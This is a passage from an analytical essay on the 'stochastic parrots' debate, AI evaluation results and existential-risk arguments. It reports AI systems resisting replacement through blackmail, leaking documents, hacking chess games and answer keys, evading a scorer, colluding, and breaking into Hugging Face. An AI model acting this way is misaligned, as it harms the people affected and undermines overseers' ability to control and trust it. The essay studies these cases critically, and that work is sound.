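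In 2020, Michael suggested a version with more content. He interpreted Bender and Koller as saying that understanding is what allows the octopus to generalise correctly, so a lack of it should show in situations unlike those the learner has met. Some evidence would support critics who adopted this view, such as GPT-4's trouble with unusual ciphers, and some would count against them, such as the recent proofs in mathematics. They would also have to say beforehand how unfamiliar a situation must be. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls a claim of this kind the most clearly falsifiable of its seven and considers it very ill or dying.

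### Koller, Mitchell and Bender

Bender and Koller's clearest failed prediction was that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM". Neither seems to have said publicly that it was wrong. They could have pointed to the worked sums on the web, but that would have meant conceding that ordinary web text contains some grounding, which weakens their argument elsewhere.

Koller's position has changed little. In the 2020 chat, Monojit Choudhury summarised the paper as claiming that "there will always be some test" that exposes a system trained only on form. Koller agreed and added that unrestricted communication would eventually expose it. His 2026 denial that current training can lead to "human-level" understanding continues his original claim, and evidence still bears on it, since he cites the models' faulty and inconsistent knowledge. His shift looks principled, except that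 he does not address the sum or whether chatbots have already survived the kind of conversation he thought would expose them.

Mitchell did not co-write the 2020 paper, so she does not have to withdraw its predictions about bears and sums. Her 2026 post openly narrows the meaning of the parrot phrase, starting in the title. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes her describing the inference from fluent language to intelligence as "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". The essay replies that the phrase had no such purpose, but concedes that the next paragraph of the 2021 paper warns about people reading intent into fluent text. Mitchell can therefore fairly say that she and her co-authors made the point at the time. The point is modest, though, because models may understand language even if their fluency is a bad argument that they do.

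Mitchell limits the phrase "stochastic parrots" to language models, which answers people who apply it to chatbots with tools. But this limit doesn't help defend the claim that language models have no model of the world. Othello-GPT learned only to predict sequences, so the phrase still applies to it under her limit, yet researchers found that it had an internal representation of the board.

Bender's record is harder to summarise because her retreat has been only partial. Her "just by chance" remark, if she meant it literally, was a new claim about performance, made two years after the release of ChatGPT. She deserves some credit for again making testable claims in her 2026 encyclopedia article, about French pronouns and about AI programs being "all separate systems".

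Bender was entitled to keep the learning claim, since she had argued for it independently and it still rules something out. Her treatment of the failed predictions is less defensible. In a lecture about ChatGPT at the Toronto children's hospital in November 2023, she illustrated the bear attack example with GPT-2's useless reply. The slide correctly labels the reply as GPT-2's, but by then anyone in the audience could have got a sensible answer from ChatGPT.

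### Critics who would rest the case on costs

Some critics think the argument about performance was a mistake. Riley (2026), in *In defense of stochastic parrots*, keeps the phrase as a description of how models work but tells his fellow sceptics to stop denying that millions of people find them useful. He compares chatbots to guns. A man in a Texas shop had a good reason to buy a gun, because six rattlesnakes had got into his house, but Riley would still like to abolish guns. Students find chatbots useful because they save effort, but he thinks that effort is how students learn.

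Riley goes too far when he says that no objective measure can settle the quality of a model's output everywhere, and that what matters in practice is whether users find it useful. A sum is right or wrong whether or not the user likes it. But his case against chatbots in schools doesn't depend on that claim. Bender and Mitchell objected to his calling them AI sceptics and to his account of what they had meant by the phrase, and he reworded the account.

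Gyges, who rejects the parrot description entirely, agrees with Riley that the usefulness of models can be the problem. According to Gyges, the Chinese government uses models in minority languages for surveillance, and people who insist that such models don't work are badly placed to oppose this.

In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) reject two common responses to better models, which are to dismiss them with the parrot phrase or to soften the criticism as they improve. They say the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", not whether language models work. They ask what people lose when they hand their thinking to a program, whether lessons in "AI literacy" add to the confusion they are supposed to cure, and who loses work, particularly in jobs that society has treated as women's.

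This argument is consistent with the 2021 paper, which was mostly about harms and who bears them. Much of it can also be tested. Researchers can measure whether students who delegate their essays learn less, and can count whose jobs disappear. Better models may well make both problems worse, so progress in AI does not undermine the argument.

Ray and Guest still want to use the parrot phrase, with what they call mechanistic precision. They contrast statistical pattern-matching with the "iterative, grounded processes that constitute thinking", which reopens the dispute about what happens inside the models. Their point about education does not depend on this contrast, because a student who gets a friend to write her essay also misses the practice, even though the friend understands English.

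## Alarming behaviour in tests, read as role-play or as predicted fiction

Ray and Guest object to what happens when chatbots do as their users ask. Safety researchers look instead for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. In their tests, models have threatened blackmail, deceived people and resisted replacement. Anyone who holds that language models have no intentions has to explain this behaviour another way. Several such explanations exist, some from people who disagree with Bender about what language models can do.

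### An email agent facing replacement

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, a program that could read a fictional company's emails and send its own. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction, that an executive would replace Alex that day with a system with the opposite goals, and that the executive was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the executive, although nobody had told them to.

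Another version kept the replacement but gave the new system the same goals as Alex. In a separate scenario, Alex was guaranteed to stay in service, and the researchers tested whether models would leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared their goal. The researchers ran each model 100 times in each version. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: conflicting goals only |
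|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none of them blackmailed anyone, although they could still have used the affair to do so. Llama leaked documents in one run out of 100.

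The researchers designed the scenario to produce this behaviour. They revised the prompts repeatedly until two Claude models misbehaved more often, and they closed off the harmless options. For example, the emails implied that the chief executive was unreachable and that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. Someone who worked on the study recalls in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, that getting models to blackmail "wasn't trivial". Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The 96% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Claude would blackmail people in a real office, and Anthropic knew of no real case at the time.

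### Characters and plots

Two years earlier, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) had proposed a way to describe such behaviour without attributing desires to models. A chatbot's prompt describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model produces what that character would be likely to say. The conversation that follows can lead the model to play a different character.

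Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. They think it doesn't settle on a character either, but keeps many possible and narrows them down as the text grows. In their view, "it is role-play all the way down", and the network behind the characters has no goals of its own.

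In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On the role-play reading, the chatbot was playing a character who wanted to survive, and Claude Opus 4 did the same two years later when it played a character called Alex in a test.

The article *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* points out that models learn from decades of stories about machines that rebel, from HAL 9000 to Skynet. On the fiction reading, when researchers build a test that resembles such a story, the model completes the familiar plot, as a model trained on detective novels might produce a murder.

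Shanahan and his co-authors mention the same films, so the two readings overlap, but they lead to different predictions about what would change the behaviour. A model that is continuing a thriller should stop misbehaving when someone replaces the thrilling details with dull ones, while a model that is playing a ruthless character should be ruthless in dull situations too.

The leaking scenario fits the fiction reading only loosely. Every model leaked documents at least some of the time, even though Alex, unlike HAL, was in no danger. Nearly any misconduct resembles some story, and a defender could say that this scenario resembled a spy novel. The fiction reading therefore explains little unless its defenders say beforehand which scenes would not produce misconduct.

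### The lesson of Nim Chimpsky

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They ask whether researchers are reading too much into the models' behaviour.

A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would do similar things. He recorded every session, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

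Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the AI research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and words such as "pretending" that imply a mind. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

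They also discuss a model that was told both to finish a set of maths problems and to shut itself down, and that sometimes blocked the shutdown. They suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a story in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, because wavering there would not be seen as a sign of danger to humanity.

Some of these criticisms fit the blackmail study badly, because it reported rates over 100 runs rather than a single striking case, and it included controls without threats or conflicts. The complaint about contrived stories fits it much better. The study's purpose also gives some support to the worry about researchers' motives. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". This is a good reason to be careful with summaries of the study,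 but it doesn't change the rates it reported.

Summerfield and his co-authors say they want better methods because they take seriously the possibility that AI could threaten humanity.

### What Bender and Hanna say, and who agrees with them

Bender has endorsed the fiction reading. In *Anthropic Imagines a Very Special Boy*, a podcast recorded live in April 2026, Hanna and Bender (2026) discussed an interview with Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher who wrote most of the document describing Claude's intended character. Bender said that output that sounds deceptive, or as if the system doesn't want to be shut down, is "definitely drawing on science fiction tropes that are part of its training data". Hanna was reminded of a plot line about a deceptive AI in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the technology's near future.

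Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports Bender's argument that current tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction. The two remarks are consistent, since a program can write lines for a fictional AI such as HAL without resembling it.

Askell agrees with part of this. In the interview, she says human text contains many characters and training draws one of them out. But she looks for "more understanding" in Claude's answers and describes Claude as having read the Greeks. Bender thought Askell was "almost getting it" but went wrong by treating the text as humanity. They broadly agree that the behaviour comes from the training text, but they disagree about what sort of thing has learned from it.

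Summerfield and his co-authors are further from Bender. They write that an AI system was the first non-human agent to master natural language, which is nearly the opposite of the stochastic parrots position.

The role-play reading is hard to reconcile with the stochastic parrots position. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer with two buyers. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the chatbot has to lie to each buyer about what that buyer doesn't know, so it must keep track of what each one knows. Someone who explains a language model's successful deceptions as good acting therefore credits it with something very like the model of a reader's mind that Bender and her co-authors said in 2021 it lacked.

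### Changing the prompt and the training text

Small changes to the prompt made a large difference in these tests, as the role-play and fiction readings predict if a model continues whatever text it receives. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the leaking scenario. It leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A short addition to the prompt raised Llama's blackmail rate from 0% to 12%. These results are hard to explain if each model has one fixed set of desires.

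Both readings also imply that a model trained on different stories about AI should behave differently. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most material about AI removed, including stories about evil machines. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news reports, research papers and film plots, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

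The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios and had them choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in each. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, but not those in the textbook scenarios.

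| Training text about AI | Harmful choices, questions from articles | Harmful choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Summerfield and his co-authors had asked for this kind of controlled comparison. It shows that what people write about AI can affect how a model answers when it is given the role of an AI. The good examples also reduced harmful choices on the textbook questions, for which the models had seen no matching documents. This suggests the models had learned something general about how an AI character behaves, not just how particular stories end, which fits the role-play reading slightly better than the fiction reading.

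The evidence that bad stories make models worse is much weaker. Guessing between the two options would produce harmful choices 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% only brought the model closer to chance. There was no rise on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on more text about bad AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of good examples lasted better through post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the post-trained model that had been given those examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

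Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting with tools, and that their post-training left out the reward training now common at leading companies.

Anthropic has since drawn a similar conclusion about its own models. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that the company had traced the origins of the blackmail, and Leslie, in IFLScience, blamed "science fiction writers". According to Daily AI Bites, a blog critical of the company, Anthropic found that combining documents about Claude's constitution with stories about well-behaved AI could reduce such misconduct to less than a third, although neither was related to the test scenario. The blackmail may have come from stories, but training Claude to give principled advice in ambiguous ethical situations also lowered the blackmail rate, from 96% to 3%.

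### Misconduct without a thriller

If fiction fully explained the alarming behaviour, models should behave well in tests that don't resemble a story. In one test, models played chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Hardly any thrillers are about cheating at chess by editing a file, but OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek-R1 hacked the game in 8%. Summerfield and his co-authors criticise the researchers who ran the test for counting some unexpected moves as hacking, but accept that the claim about o3 seems warranted.

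According to IBM's 2026 podcast episode *AI code security*, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, then found and decrypted the answer key. The episode also covers a report from Alibaba about an agent that broke out of its restrictions and started mining cryptocurrency, and includes a discussion of whether such agents are trying too hard to maximise rewards.

Rewards are a plausible cause of this behaviour. Training that rewards a win or a correct answer, without checking how the model got it, will also reward cheating that works. Summerfield and his co-authors give poorly specified rewards as one reason scheming is possible in principle. Removing every science fiction novel from the training text would not prevent cheating learned in this way. Such cheating is also hard to describe as role-play in Shanahan's sense. He and his co-authors were writing mainly about models before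 any reward training, and said its effect on their metaphor was unclear.

### Behaviour when a model suspects a test

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, it called 64.8% evaluations and 21.4% real, and gave no verdict in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called evaluations.

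These figures imply an overall blackmail rate between 16% and 30%, depending on how many of the runs without a verdict involved blackmail. Without the question, the rate was at least 86%. Raising the possibility of a test seems to have prevented most of the blackmail.

This counts against the comforting idea that the model threatened the executive because it could tell that he was invented, but it does not refute the fiction reading. Characters in a thriller believe that the events are real, so a model predicting a thriller would write that they are. A machine that says it is in a test fits a different kind of story, in which it behaves well. The researchers also did not control in which runs the model judged the scenario to be real. The model may have been more likely to write "real" in runs that were already heading towards blackmail, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached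 its decision. Varying the realism of the emails would be a cleaner test.

Newer models are much more likely to raise the possibility that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Help Net Security wrote in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. According to Anthropic, this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

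Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. The model may behave well only because of that suspicion, as the figures for Opus 4 suggest. It may also behave badly because it treats the situation as a game in which nobody gets hurt, and might act differently towards a real person. This is a serious problem for safety checks because, according to *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents.

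The 96% figure shows how well the model can tell tests from real use only when compared with how often it suspects a test in ordinary conversations. If that rate were also 96%, the model would have no way to save its good behaviour for tests. If it were 1%, the model could behave well almost exclusively when it was being tested.

A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. For case studies published in 2026, Anthropic mainly chose runs in which the model never said it was being evaluated, but described this as "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

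Summerfield and his co-authors doubt that "awareness" is the right word. In the research they criticise, models judged whether transcripts came from evaluations. They point out that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Their objection applies less well to the 96% figure, which concerns what a model wrote about its own situation. The model might still have picked up the habit of making such remarks from the many texts about AI testing. For safety, it matters more whether a model's behaviour changes when it makes such remarks, as Opus 4's did.

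### Harm done in character

Calling blackmail role-play makes it sound harmless, because stage actors use fake weapons and everyone involved knows it is a play. Summerfield and his co-authors make this comparison to acting. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be gentle at home, so the performance does not reveal what the actor wants or predict what they will do elsewhere.

Comparing a chatbot to an actor is reassuring only if there is someone behind the role who can stop playing it. Shanahan and his co-authors deny that there is any such person behind a chatbot's characters. If they are right, nobody with better values will step in when the role-play becomes dangerous. The risk then depends on which characters a model plays in real use, how often it plays them and what they can do.

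An agent that plays a blackmailer and has an email account sends the email, and the executive who receives it faces the same decision whether the agent wanted to survive or was only continuing a story about wanting to. Shanahan and his co-authors made this point in 2023, writing that someone tricked into sending real money to a real bank account would find little consolation in learning that the agent was playing a role. Harm from a test can also reach outside it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models.

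We can predict such harm without settling what models want. In a commentary on the blackmail study, LawAI says it isn't crediting the models with "true" intentions. It argues that their behaviour is best understood through the threat of replacement and the incentives this creates. The control runs support this approach, since the blackmail disappeared when the threat and the conflict were removed.

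Summerfield and his co-authors offer a better reason for comfort than the comparison with actors. They argue that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is less dangerous, because a fully compliant model will do what people tell it. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

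## From the denial of understanding to the rejection of existential risk

Bender, Gebru and their allies reject the idea of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They don't accept that alarming test results are a sign of worse to come. They give several arguments, most of which don't depend on the claim that language models lack understanding.

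### The pause letter and the answers to it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. One of its questions, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), was whether to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter cited the stochastic parrots paper as evidence that AI poses serious risks.

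Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell replied within days to the letter calling for an AI pause. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also called longtermism "a dangerous ideology", as TechCrunch reported in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*. Longtermists hold that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. A summary of the reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

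In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Goudarzi, 2023). In August Bender and Hanna replied in Scientific American. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care, and wrote that these, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity", are the real threat.

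Bender and Hanna have kept to this view. They discussed the forecast *AI 2027* in an episode of their podcast, *AGI* (Bender and Hanna, 2025), and published an article, "The Myth of AGI", in June 2025. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI, their notes to the episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) described it as part of his "descent into doomerism".

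### Which arguments need the denial

| Argument against worrying about extinction | If language models do understand |
|---|---|
| They have no goals, so they can't turn against people | Loses its main support |
| "AGI" has no definition, and text prediction doesn't lead to it | The first half stands; the second is weaker |
| The idea comes from an ideology that ranks people by intelligence | Stands |
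| It diverts attention from present harm | Stands |
| People and companies are responsible for what their systems do | Stands |
| Talk of doom and talk of boom sell the same product | Stands |

Bender argues in her encyclopedia article that nobody has settled whether "AI" means a system that can do something only people could do before, or one that can do anything people can do. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres concluded from this in 2024 that researchers should work on defined tasks, because nobody can test a system for safety if it has no defined job. This is a good argument against trying to build AGI, but a poor reason not to worry about it, because a company that builds something it can't test is taking a risk even if nobody can define what it has built.

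Gebru and Torres also traced the goal of AGI to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As Bender summarises their case, these movements share members and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In this account, they rank people by supposed intelligence and treat present suffering as unimportant compared with a future in which huge numbers of simulated people live in data centres across the galaxy.

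The history may explain why some wealthy donors care more about extinction than about wage theft. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. But the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. People can also object to extinction without accepting longtermism, since a disaster in the next twenty years would kill people alive now.

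Whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms is an empirical question. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Her objection would be right if politicians and funders had a fixed amount of concern for AI and directed it to extinction. But fearing some AI might instead make them more willing to regulate all of it. Researchers could check by comparing how much money and parliamentary time went to present harms before and after 2023.

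Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, took a position between the two camps. She said that AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to make existential risks worse, for example by affecting how people make decisions about climate change or nuclear war. Her argument does not depend on machines having minds, so denying that language models understand does not affect it.

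Bender supports the argument about responsibility with work by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 identified four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for software. Many people work on it, licences disclaim liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people are tempted to blame the computer. None of these obstacles depends on what the computer understands. The law often makes employers liable for their employees' mistakes, even though employees understand what they are told.

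### Danger from a badly chosen objective

Only the argument about goals goes directly from the denial of understanding to safety. Its premises are that only a system with goals could take control from people or wipe them out, and that a language model has no goals because it understands nothing. The conclusion is that a language model could not do either.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects this inference but not the criticism of language models. In a letter to Bender and Koller, he praised their 2020 paper and used the phrase "randomized parrots". He also signed the pause letter, as Communications of the ACM reported.

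These positions are consistent because Russell's worry in *Human Compatible* (2019) is about competence and objectives. A machine that is good at achieving an objective will do whatever achieves it, including things its designers forgot to rule out. Suppose a system can influence n features of the world but its objective depends on only k of them. It will often push the other n − k features to extreme values if doing so helps even slightly, and people may care a great deal about some of those features.

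Suppose an agent receives 1 point for passing a test and 0 for failing, and a faulty question makes the test impossible to pass honestly. Honest work then has an expected score of 0. If tampering with the scoring works one time in a hundred, tampering has an expected score of 0.01, so a system that selects the action with the higher expected score will tamper. Suppose tampering also does damage D to another company. People would want the system to maximise the score minus D, but its objective contains only the score, so it makes the same choice whether D is a dollar or a billion dollars.

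"Goal" here means only that the system reliably selects actions that lead to a certain result. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense. It doesn't know what a king is, but that doesn't stop it from checkmating its opponents. The critics can fairly insist that Stockfish has no desires, but anyone predicting its next move should assume that it will try to win.

The critics' best answer is that Russell's argument assumes competence, which they think the systems lack. In an October 2026 interview described in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru complained that company leaders advertise "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. A system too unreliable to carry out a long plan against human resistance is unlikely to take over the world, whatever its objective.

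But this answer depends on the performance claim, not the description claim. If a lack of understanding makes systems incompetent, they are less dangerous, but their recent successes in mathematics and programming are evidence against that incompetence. If systems can perform at any level without understanding, we can't infer from its absence what they could do to us. Critics can't protect the denial from test results by saying that a lack of understanding is compatible with any level of performance, and then dismiss the risk by assuming that it makes systems incompetent.

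Russell's argument also has a gap. He explains what would happen if a sufficiently capable system had the wrong objective, but not how likely that is or how capable the system would have to be. A system's ability to prove theorems doesn't show that it could resist governments trying to switch it off.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI provided a real case to test these ideas against. It was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

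Roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right data for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to evade, so the answers they already had would have passed.

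METR's evidence has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model involved and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

The best case for a parrot description comes from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI and an ally of the critics. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026), she says that much of the agents' language resembles hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, and asks what data OpenAI had trained them on. This could well explain the agents' tone, including that of one agent's reasoning just after it found the others: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". It doesn't explain why the attack worked, because Hugging Face's servers responded to the commands they received, no matter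 how closely those commands resembled the training data.

Describing the agents in terms of goals explains more of what happened, including why agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, why they kept going when they already had the right data, and why so much of their effort concerned the scoring program. It does not support the idea that they wanted to survive or gain power. In the cases METR examined, agents tampered with their records to fool the automated scorer, not people.

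But the agents didn't behave like Russell's simple maximiser either. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". Khlaaf points out that OpenAI and Anthropic train agents to work together, and that both companies advertise this. Training had evidently given the agents a broader objective than a high score for each one, and nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly what it was.

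Khlaaf calls the incident negligence, saying that OpenAI gave agents hacking tools, put them in an insecure environment and didn't watch them. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, sources told Reuters that OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over, when Hugging Face posted about it on 16 July. Khlaaf is mistaken, however, in saying that OpenAI set an impossible task to see what would happen.

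Khlaaf's account needs negligence to explain why nobody stopped the agents, and goals to explain what the agents did. She denies that they had intent, but says they were "pursuing an objective they have been trained to do", which is Russell's argument in almost his own terms. Asked whether AI could have a runaway and catastrophic effect, she said yes and compared it to Chernobyl, adding that the cause would be negligence and not intelligence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues from the other side of the debate that a company can be responsible for models it doesn't fully control.

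Bender and Hanna discussed the break-in on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, on 3 August, before METR's report came out. In the episode notes, they put "cyber incident" in quotation marks and mocked claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". They mainly targeted Altman, who had said that the singularity, a point of runaway technological change, had arrived. They were right that the attack is no evidence of consciousness, but it was a problem for Hugging Face whether or not the attackers were conscious.

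In February, *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* (Muldowney, Hanna and Bender, 2026) had dismissed a similar story, that agents were plotting on a social network built for them, and noted that a person had to give each agent access. That verdict also fits the OpenAI case badly, because no one at OpenAI gave the agents their message board.

Other sceptics criticised how the incident was described without denying that it happened. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) objected to a popular retelling about secret AI civilisations. He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who criticised the same language but agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the system "didn't 'go rogue' in the sci-fi sense" but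 had treated the internet as an obstacle to its goal.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went much further in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. PBS quotes her as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf rejects this, and METR's report doesn't establish it, since its scope also excluded whether the agents would have done anything worse. The break-in is good evidence that agents can do serious harm while pursuing a badly specified objective. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents never met determined opposition and most of their runs simply ended.

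### Whether fear sells

The critics also have an explanation for why so many powerful people talk about extinction. In November 2026 Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI*, that utopia and apocalypse belong to one message, that the machine will save humanity if the right people control it and destroy humanity if anyone else does. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up such talk because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts.

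There is some evidence for this. The heads of two leading AI companies signed the extinction statement but kept building the technology. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and founded an AI company the same year. After the break-in, OpenAI and other companies signed a letter warning of a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and Khlaaf says OpenAI is "trying to sell you the solution to the very problem they created". Gebru argues that companies exaggerate the power of their systems so that they can write their own rules and avoid liability under existing law.

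Other evidence counts against the view that warnings of existential risk serve to sell AI products. Russell had no AI product to sell, and the pause letter asked for a halt that would have hurt the leading companies. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it. The fear is also older than the products. Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, why he worried more about AI than about climate change, and he replied that only AI could kill every human.

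The computer scientist Cal Newport is critical of the companies' rhetoric, but he doubts that it was a plan to attract investment. He thinks their leaders "just kept talking the way that every single person they knew was talking". This would explain why the talk continued even when it frightened customers. It also fits Gebru's view that a shared ideology drives the rhetoric, though it implies that the leaders sincerely believe in that ideology.

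Her version of the marketing argument is hard to test. She told Duran that companies used the rhetoric to prepare to sell shares to the public, and then that they were using it "as an excuse not to IPO". Her explanation fits both outcomes, so neither is evidence for it. A better test would be whether companies admit to incidents that make them look careless as well as powerful. Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke into another company's systems in three internal tests, according to CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*. But such incidents also make the models look powerful, so the disclosure doesn't settle whether the rhetoric is marketing.

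If the marketing argument is entirely correct, company leaders would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real. We should then ignore their warnings as evidence, rather than conclude that the danger is imaginary. Similarly, an insurance salesman has a motive to warn of a flood, but that is no reason to think the river won't flood.

### Demands the two sides share

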